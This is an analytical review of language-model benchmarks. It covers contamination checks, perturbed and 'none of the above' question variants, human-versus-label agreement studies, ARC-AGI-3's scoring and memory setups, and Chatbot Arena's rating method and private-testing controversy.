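If GPT-4's score fell by 20 points and candidates' scores by 12, for example, eight points of GPT-4's fall would remain unexplained. AGIEval's data don't allow this calculation because they include only one human average for Gaokao maths, not one for each year. The calculation would also assume that what is hard for people is equally hard for models. Testing a later model, whose training data could have included both sets of questions, would avoid that assumption. If that model also scored about 20 points lower on the 2022 maths questions, GPT-4's fall would be little evidence of contamination.

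### New names and numbers

Researchers can rewrite an old exam instead of waiting for a new one. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. A variant of Natalia's problem might have Omar selling 64 clips in April and half as many in May. The team made 50 variants of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models. The models scored consistently lower on the variants than on the originals, which the team took as evidence that language models of the time could not really reason.

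Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and reached a more cautious conclusion. If one variant of a problem is hard for a model, the other 49 probably are too, so the 50 variants are not independent pieces of evidence. When their statistical model allowed each template to have its own difficulty, the change in score was significant for only eight of the 20 models, even before correcting for the number of models tested.

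They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of the numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Natalia's problem contains only one numeral, 48, so its γ is about 1.7. If she sold 480 clips, γ would be about 2.7, although the reasoning would be the same. Controlling for γ made the difference between originals and variants non-significant for four of the eight models. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the variants when it could write a program to do the sums, so it apparently had trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate.

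This is a good reason to doubt the sweeping conclusion, but it does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also tested only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about whether current frontier models are affected.

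Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder variants, some with an extra clause that required one more step and others with an irrelevant clause. An extra step changes the reasoning, so lower scores on those problems are no surprise. An irrelevant clause should make no difference, but it makes the problem longer, and length alone might cause mistakes. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) therefore includes control problems with harmless filler of the same length. Without this control, one can't tell whether a model was misled by the clause's content or merely handled long questions badly.

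*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems but changes them in seven ways, each at several strengths. Irrelevant context caused a collapse in only one model, GPT-4o mini. The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording. The large drops in earlier studies therefore seem to reflect the models of that time more than language models in general.

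### "None of the other answers"

Changing the numbers works only for questions that contain numbers. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses a change that suits almost any multiple-choice question. It replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice, so a model can no longer succeed by recognising familiar words in the right answer.

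Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. They changed 100 questions, and a clinician confirmed that no other option was correct for 68 of them.

| Model | Right on the original 68 | Right after the change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
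| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

The changed version requires a harder judgement than the original, so Bedi and colleagues are only partly right to argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both and that a model that reasons should do equally well. In the original, a doctor can choose the best of four treatments without deciding whether the second best would also be acceptable, whereas in the changed version the doctor has to rule out every treatment on the list.

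People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% in this case. In the paper's own tests on MMLU questions, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, a drop of 25 points compared with the students' 20. The questions were different, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable, but a fall of this size is not unique to models.

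Some models also seem to avoid the "none of the others" option regardless of what they know. In the study by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU fell from 66% to 9%, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. They suggest that models have learned from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is rarely right. Tam and colleagues found support for this when they briefly trained a small Llama model on such questions. Its score where "none of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed (63.2% to 63.6%). The model had not learned much about the subjects, so it had probably failed earlier largely because it avoided that option. After the training, it also chose the option too often, and its score where "none of the above" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

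Memory of particular questions explains only part of the drop. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also tested models on 950 questions from Spanish university entrance-level exams that had never been public. Models lost an average of 50% of their original accuracy on these questions, compared with 57% on MMLU. The larger loss on the public questions may be a sign of contamination, but most of the drop occurred even on questions the models could not have seen.

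### Do current models still choose a wrong option?

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested newer models on 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro with the correct option removed. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and said that a right answer would score four points, a wrong answer minus one, and abstaining zero.

The results are much better than those from 2025, although the questions and instructions also differ. GPT-5 answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly. When the correct option was removed, it still chose a wrong one in 10.2% of the questions counted, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kim and Jung counted only questions that each model had solved every time in their original form, so lack of knowledge is not a good explanation for these errors.

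A model that was unsure could have been gambling. If it assigns an option probability p of being right, choosing that option earns 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. With a penalty of two points instead of one, p would have to be above 33%, so a model gambling this way would abstain more often. But changing the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 12.8% of cases with the one-point penalty and 13.2% with the two-point one. The instructions mattered far more. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2% when the instructions mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong.

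Models do worse outside mathematics, where they can't calculate the answer and see that it is missing. On questions from many MMLU subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 medical cases in which the right diagnosis was not on the list. GPT-6 Luna chose "none of the above" in only four. With so few cases, its true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 45%, but even 45% would be poor.

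A model could do well on such cases by choosing "none of the above" often. The rheumatology study also tested a model called Laya, which chose it in nine of the 18 cases where it was the correct answer, but also in 32 of the 52 where it wasn't. GPT-6 Luna never chose it wrongly. *DialToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's thoughts in conversations, reports the same check on five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose "none of the above" correctly in 53% to 99% of cases and wrongly about a tenth as often, so they weren't just choosing it when confused.

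### How much could memory add to a score?

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested more directly for memorization. They showed models only the four answer options of a medical exam question and asked them to reconstruct the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. A human expert checked 50 of its judgements, including some on free-text answers, and agreed with 49. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest 9.3%.

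A match does not prove that a model has seen the question. Four rare diseases with one symptom in common may make the question fairly easy to guess, and models that know more medicine should be better at guessing it. Models that reconstructed more questions did score higher on the exams, with a correlation of 0.87, but either memory or medical knowledge would produce that correlation.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and could not reconstruct. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on those they could. For a model that can reconstruct 27% of the questions, this advantage adds only about two points to the total score (0.27 × 7.4). Even if the whole advantage came from memory, it would be a small part of a score above 80%. Memory could add more than two points, however, because a model may remember the answer to a question without being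 able to reconstruct the question from the options.

Removing the answer options made a much larger difference. When Nananukul and Kejriwal asked for an answer in words instead, average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses account for only about six points of the drop. Some of the rest may come from questions that make little sense without their options, such as "Which of these statements is true?" But much of it is probably because coming up with a diagnosis is harder than recognising one. Doctors have to diagnose patients without a list of four options, so the drop is a more serious problem for claims about medical practice than the two points from memory.

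### Exams that models cannot have seen

Models cannot have memorized the questions on a private or brand-new exam, so the questions don't need to be altered. The private Spanish exams can be compared with MMLU because the same models took both. In English, the models averaged about 69% on the original versions of the private questions and 66% on MMLU. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 92% on the private questions and 89% on MMLU. The private exam may have been easier, and some of its questions had only three options, but these models clearly did not need to have seen the questions to do well.

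Mathematics contests provide new questions every year. MathArena, a project that began in 2025, tests models on contests soon after they take place. A contest that is new to one model may be in the training data of the next, so the timing has to be checked for each model. MedBullets, one of the medical sets that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, contains questions posted since April 2022. Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it than on MedQA. But the questions had been public for years when the researchers ran their tests in 2026, and models could reconstruct about as many of them as of the older questions. The lower scores are therefore more likely due to harder questions than to a lack of contamination.

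Researchers can also generate new questions whenever they need them. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark designed for this. But researchers must check each new set for wrong answer keys, and there are no human scores until people have taken it. Official exams come with an answer key and thousands of human candidates, which is a good reason to keep using them. Still, a model's score published days after an exam may leave out the proofs and essays.

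New exams also tend to resemble old ones. Examiners want candidates to be able to prepare, so they keep to a syllabus and reuse types of problem. A model trained on 20 years of Gaokao papers may have practised nearly every type in next year's paper. This is no more cheating for a model than for a student, and solving a new problem of a familiar type can take reasoning. But the objective questions will again supply the facts candidates need and have one answer the examiners already know. A high score on them doesn't show how well the model would do on a task without those features, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

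## Experiments that give people and models the same tasks

Researchers can collect new data from people on the same tasks that models will face, rather than rely on an exam's answer key and on human scores that often come from someone else's study. Ying and colleagues did this to find out whether people agree with the answer keys of existing benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, has people play unfamiliar games and uses the number of moves they need as the standard for models.

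### Nine answer keys checked against people

Ying and colleagues randomly selected 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of social, moral and common-sense judgement. Seven belong to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The other two measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They recruited 117 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and collected 2,685 responses.

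Participants gave ratings on a slider from 0 to 100, for example from "definitely not ironic" to "definitely ironic", and gave their confidence on a second slider. The researchers converted the ratings into answers. On most two-option tasks, a rating counted as agreeing with the official label if it was on the label's side of 50. Where each option had its own slider, the highest-rated option counted as the person's answer.

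| Task | Options | Agreement with the official label (%) | Responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88 | 10 |
| Theory of mind (BigToM) | 2 | 82 | 9.5 |
| Irony | 2 | 73 | 9 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73 | 7 |
| Dark humour | 2 | 73 | 22 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72 | 11 |
| Social situations (Social IQA) | 3 | 68 | 6 |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53 | 4 |
| Supportive language | 3 | 45 | 11 |

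The average over the nine tasks is 69.7%. For supportive language, people agreed with the labels less than half the time, but more often than guessing would produce. Ying and colleagues say that people did worse than chance on this task, which they put at 50%. But the task has three possible labels (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so by their rule for calculating chance it should be 33%.

Agreement of 69.7% doesn't establish how many labels are wrong, because different patterns of answers can produce the same average. Suppose that agreement on a task is 73%. That could mean that 73 people in 100 accept the label on every item, in which case the majority supports the whole key, or that everyone accepts 73% of the labels and rejects the rest, in which case 27% of the key is wrong. Telling these cases apart requires looking at single items. For "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting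 one", which is labeled "ironic", people's ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. In another item, Jan searches a house because she is scared that a robber might be there, and the question is why. The only answer marked correct is that she "was afraid of criminals", but most participants also found "be safe" and "secure" highly likely.

The researchers chose these benchmarks because they require subjective judgements, so the results cannot be used to assess the quality of answer keys in mathematics or law.

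### The remark about her art

The clearest mismatch is the remark about quotations and a woman's art, which was labelled "unsupportive" but received an average supportiveness rating of 69.4 from people. On this task, ratings up to 33 counted as unsupportive, 34 to 66 as neutral and 67 or more as supportive, so the average is only just in the supportive range.

The ratings had a standard deviation of 21.6. With about 11 raters, the average has a standard error of 21.6/√11, or about 6.5 points, and a 95% interval from roughly 55 to 84. That interval is too wide to tell whether people in general would find the remark supportive or neutral, but it rules out "unsupportive" as the usual reading. If the ratings followed a bell curve, only about one person in 20 would agree with the label.

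The label may still have been right in the sentence's original context. The task comes from a dataset of messages in online communities, but participants saw the sentence alone. If it was a reply to someone who had just objected to the quotations, it would contradict that person rather than support them. Ying and colleagues distinguish items that are hard to judge from items that people understand in different ways, and either could produce a spread of ratings.

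The confidence slider also helps distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. Their example is The Dress, a photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. Almost nobody who looks at it is in doubt, but an average over both groups would look like general uncertainty.

### Scoring a model against a spread of answers

When people disagree, a benchmark can compare a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers. As an invented example, suppose ten people classify a remark and researchers ask each of three models the same question ten times.

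| | Unsupportive | Neutral | Supportive | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |

Model C scores highest, at 60%, if the official label is "unsupportive", and model A scores highest, at 100%, if the label is the majority's answer. Model B comes closest to the way people answered, but it would rank second under either label.

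The last column is the Wasserstein distance, one of two measures that Ying and colleagues suggest. It is the amount of one distribution that has to move to produce the other, multiplied by how far it moves. To turn model A's answers into the people's, three answers in ten must move one step, from supportive to neutral, and one must move two steps, which gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

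D = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the share of people who give an answer and q is the share of the model's responses that match it. Model B gets 0.04 and model C about 0.90. Model A gets infinity, because four of the ten people gave answers that the model never gave. This measure also ignores the order of the options, so it treats confusing "supportive" with "neutral" as no better than confusing it with "unsupportive". For ordered answers like these, the Wasserstein distance seems the better choice.

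A distance also needs a baseline. Two groups of ten people, drawn at random from a population that answers in the proportions above, would differ from each other by about 0.27 on average. Model B's distance is already smaller than that, so requiring it to be smaller still would mean requiring the model to match the random variation in one sample. With only four responses per item, as in the ambiguous stories, this variation would be larger than most differences between models. The data that Ying and colleagues collected are enough to cast doubt on particular labels, but they include too few responses per item to score models item by item. Ying and colleagues did not test any model, so their study does not show how human-like current models are.

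Ten answers from one model also differ from ten people's answers. Someone who thinks a self-driving car should swerve to save the larger group will probably say so again in the next dilemma, but a model that picks at random in the right proportions could match the spread of human answers on every question without resembling any one person. Ying and colleagues therefore want researchers to check patterns across questions too, for example by asking a model to answer as a utilitarian would and seeing whether its answers stay consistent.

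### Recommendations for human-like AI

At a minimum, they want anyone who calls a model human-like to have data from humans, and from enough people for the result to be repeatable. Benchmarks should also record how unsure each person was and keep the full range of responses, whereas many now keep only the majority answer.

Ying and colleagues also want designers to begin with a theory of the ability being tested. Many theory-of-mind benchmarks rely on the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists devised to detect a stage in children's development. In the test, a child has to say where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was out. A review they cite found 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind, so a model that passes this one has shown only a little of the ability, and the test may well have been in its training data. Finally, they want tasks to be closer to real situations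 and to include ambiguous items, which designers now tend to remove because annotators disagree about them.

All this applies only where human opinion is the best standard available, which rules out theorem proving. Even for social judgements, a model that matches people also matches their prejudices, and Ying and colleagues leave open which human errors a model should share. They say their advice may not apply to ARC-AGI because, in their view, it tests abstract reasoning at the level of the best human experts. ARC-AGI does have a different aim, but the people in its latest human study were members of the public.

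### Intelligence as efficient learning

ARC-AGI grew out of Chollet's proposal to test how well machines acquire new skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system starts with, experience is the practice it gets, and the difficulty of generalising depends on how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Suppose two people who have never played a similar game become equally good at a new card game, one after five rounds and the other after fifty. The quicker learner would be more intelligent by this definition.

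*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical objection that defining intelligence by one class of abstract puzzle risks measuring only how good a system is at those puzzles.

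The first two versions of the test consist of coloured-grid puzzles. People take about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 on one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 that spring, while people average 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

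The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show that the data included the private test puzzles.

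Small specialised systems support the objection about puzzle aptitude more directly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on a public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It has 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody would expect a model of that size to have much general intelligence. Its score is close to the best commercial score of a year earlier, though the two results may come from different sets of puzzles.

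### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small video games instead of grid puzzles. The player sees 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. In tu93, one of the public games, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

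The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. The games rely on what they call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, things fall and some things act on purpose. Each game should have at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what came before. For every level after the first, the designers aimed for random key presses to succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

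The foundation has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly work in different ways, so that practice on the public ones should help only to a limited extent.

### The people behind the baseline

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people came to a testing centre in San Francisco and tried 414 candidate games. Each person had 90 minutes, received $115 to $140, and earned another $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once each. The foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

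As with ARC-AGI-2, this is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished one game, r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The success rate is probably lower on the private games, since they are harder. A rule of two successes in ten also lets through some very hard games. A game that only one person in ten can finish still has about a 26% chance of passing.

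The human results enter the score through a formula that compares numbers of actions. *VISTA* (2026), a study of one AI system on these games, gives it as the official scoring program calculates it:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took to complete a level, and h is the median number among the people who completed it. With an even number of people, h is the higher of the two middle values. If h is 10 and the model took 20 actions, it scores 25% for the level. It scores 1% if it took 100 actions and 0% if it never finished. The launch paper prints the formula with the square outside the brackets, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but its text and *VISTA* both give the maximum as 115%.

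Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so the first level is worth 4.8% of the game's score and the last 28.6%. A model that completed the first three levels using twice as many actions as people would score (6/21) × 25%, or about 7%. The final score is the average over all games.

Only people who completed a level count towards h. On the last level of bp35, that is two of the 14 people. A score of 100% therefore represents someone who matches a typical successful player on every level of every game, which few real people do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's own logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model could score well above the average participant and still seem to be only halfway to human level.

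Until the foundation revised the scoring, h came from the second-best player, a stricter baseline that made some levels depend too much on one person's luck. The new baseline and a higher cap on each level together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest on the private games, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Because of the squaring and the weights, a model that finished only the first level of a six-level game, with three times as many actions as people, would get about 0.5% for that game. A score of 0.50% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved one game in 200. Still, models that score this low get stuck on the introductory level or soon after it.

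By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. Later results depend heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning from move to move, and its developer's software summarises the history when it gets long.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
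|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which does not specify the setup. The page's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match those models' adapted runs, so the 97.7% may also come from an adapted run.

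The models' ranking also changes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard setup but trails it slightly in the adapted one. In the adapted setup, all four models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark hardly separates them.

### Memory between moves

OpenAI drew attention to the setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than its developers expected. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with software that kept the reasoning and summarised the history. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

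According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same setup for every model, without company-specific settings. It has since started publishing both results. It also says that a future AGI should be able to play well using only its own notes.

The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people. The testers in San Francisco had no notepad, but they could remember why they had made their last move. In the standard setup, a model loses any reasoning it hasn't written in its notes. That setup makes more sense for comparing models with one another, provided that readers know it also tests how well a model takes notes.

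GPT-6 Astra's results show how large that part of the test is. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning its testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, with the lowest score at the reasoning setting "none". This suggests that discovering the rules was not the main difficulty, because the model would then have struggled in both setups. The model took good notes when it had to. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing mechanisms that it identified by colour number. But notes like these evidently left out something the model needed.

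Even the standard setup has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. The March prompt said only that the whole reply would be available on the next turn. This change may explain some of the rise in standard scores since March.

Researchers at Duke University studied three public games, then wrote a program around Opus 4.6 that, unlike general memory settings, was built for the games. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation reasonably concludes that such programs may not work on new games, and leaves them out of its official scores.

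Its conclusion that the models had no trouble perceiving the grids is less convincing, because the Duke program let the model run code on past frames, which could have made up for poor perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) provides some evidence that perception mattered. It rewrote five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games, cleared every level of all five. People had an advantage in the number of steps on the original games but not on the text versions. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions were not exact copies, and the comparison can't show exactly how much of the low score came from the visual format. Still, the result makes it hard to interpret that score as a near-total inability to work out rules.

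### Better learners or more practice?

The adapted results don't show how the models became so good. Training on many similar games could explain it, even if no private game leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on a particular kind of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that it doesn't rule out broader gains in reasoning. His caution is justified because the test used so few games.

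ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of intelligence as Chollet defined it. The score counts the actions a player takes in a new game, which is a fair measure of experience with that game, but it excludes earlier practice. A model that had practised on a million generated games might need very few moves in the next one, as a keen gamer might, and on Chollet's definition both should get less credit for it. The secret games limit this problem but can't remove it, because only the developers know what their models practised on. The score also excludes how long a player thinks. GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus bonuses.

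Even so, GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup at its highest reasoning level, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Both the model and the people were playing the games for the first time. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a frontier model understood a game, it played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize says that this is not proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require inventing new ideas.

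The low scores in March were no better as evidence about general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for tasks on which people beat models will find some, but the size of the gap on those tasks doesn't show how common such tasks are. Eight months is also a short time for a gap in general intelligence to close. The early scores more plausibly reflected a few specific obstacles, including lost memory and an unfamiliar format, along with a real weakness in exploring that later training reduced.

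### Likeness, learning and the people in the sample

Ying and colleagues would not count GPT-6 Astra's performance as human-like, because the model needs half as many moves as people do. A model that never hesitates over an ambiguous joke would be unlike people in the same way. ARC-AGI-3, however, gives higher scores for using fewer moves than people, up to a cap. A model can therefore pass either kind of test while failing the other, so claims about "human" performance need to specify which kind they are based on.

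The game data could also be used to test whether models play like people. The foundation has published step-by-step recordings of people playing the public games. In cd82, two of 11 players never got past the second level, while eight of the other nine finished the game. Researchers could check whether models get stuck in the same places and recover in the same way, which a score based on the median number of actions doesn't measure.

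The results of both designs depend on who took part. The 117 people on Prolific had chosen to do online studies for $15 an hour, and moral judgements vary between cultures, so a model that matched their answers might match few other groups. The game players were people who could spend an hour and a half at a testing centre in San Francisco. They varied in age, education and occupation, but ARC Prize itself calls the group that tried each game a small uncontrolled panel. It also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. This is sensible when measuring ability, but it makes the remaining players look more persistent than the public.

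Which people researchers test may matter less for learning new games than for moral questions, because a game's rules determine who wins. The human baseline still depends on how researchers combine the results. In an independent study cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set of earlier ARC puzzles, but 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers who tried them.

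## Open-ended answers and professional work judged by people

Essays, legal memos and floor plans have no rules that determine a winner, as an ARC-AGI game does, so AGIEval left out every exam question that needed a human marker. Other researchers have kept such tasks and either paid people to mark them or had the public do it for free. Some ask people which of two answers they prefer, and others ask whether a client would accept the work.

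### How votes become a ranking

Anyone can judge models on Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Because visitors bring their own requests, they can reward qualities that aren't in any answer key, such as a tactful tone in an email to a landlord.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain why the site can't simply rank models by how often they win. Win rates ignore the strength of the opponents, so a model that mostly met weak ones would look too good. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each language model a rating and predicts votes from the difference d between two ratings:

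P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B. A difference of 100 points gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, so A's rating should be 100 points higher than B's. If B also wins 64 of 100 votes against C, A's rating is 200 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. When there are hundreds of models, a computer looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely.

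This works only if one number describes a model well. If model A is better at code and model C is better at poems, the result depends on what visitors ask for that month.

### Private tests on the Arena

Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

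This would raise the company's top rating through luck even if all the versions were equally good. With 27 versions and a standard error of 10 points per rating, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. That advantage is small, equivalent to winning 53% of votes against an equal opponent, but it can decide the order of closely ranked models. In practice the versions differ, so the company can also pick the one that best suits the voters' taste. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

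Large companies also got more data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Visitors' requests are useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so human votes might not rise as much.

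The site had also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model keeps a rating based on old opponents and old requests. If enough models are retired, there may be few votes comparing models from different remaining groups, so the formula has little evidence for how far apart the groups are.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few votes. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't change the counts. They want the Arena to publish every score permanently, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, and retire open and closed models at equal rates.

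The Arena's organisers replied that they invited every company to submit models, that a company which submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. This is a reasonable answer about access, but the statistical problem remains. A simple remedy would be to discard the votes that a company used to choose its best version and rate the released model on new votes only.

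*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical requests. This criticism is too harsh for many requests, since someone who asks for a birthday poem knows whether they like it. It is stronger for tax questions, because a user who could spot a mistake in the answer would probably not have needed to ask.

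### Ratings after 20 minutes of joint work

Arena visitors give one vote, usually without saying what they liked. Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, asked 82 current or former postgraduate students for more detail. Each chose a task in their own field, such as reviewing the literature on a topic or proposing a new hypothesis, and worked on it with a model for 20 minutes. They then rated the model from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including accuracy, depth, relevance, speed, and how well it responded to feedback.

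The study includes 604 of these sessions. Grok-3 had the highest average rating, 4.30, followed by Gemini-2.5 with 4.09, DeepSeek-R1 with 4.08 and OpenAI's o3-mini with 3.91. The order changed on the separate ratings. Gemini-2.5 scored highest for accuracy but lowest for saving the user time, and o3-mini came second for saving time despite being last overall. A student who needs a quick answer might therefore reasonably choose a different model from one who is checking a thesis chapter.

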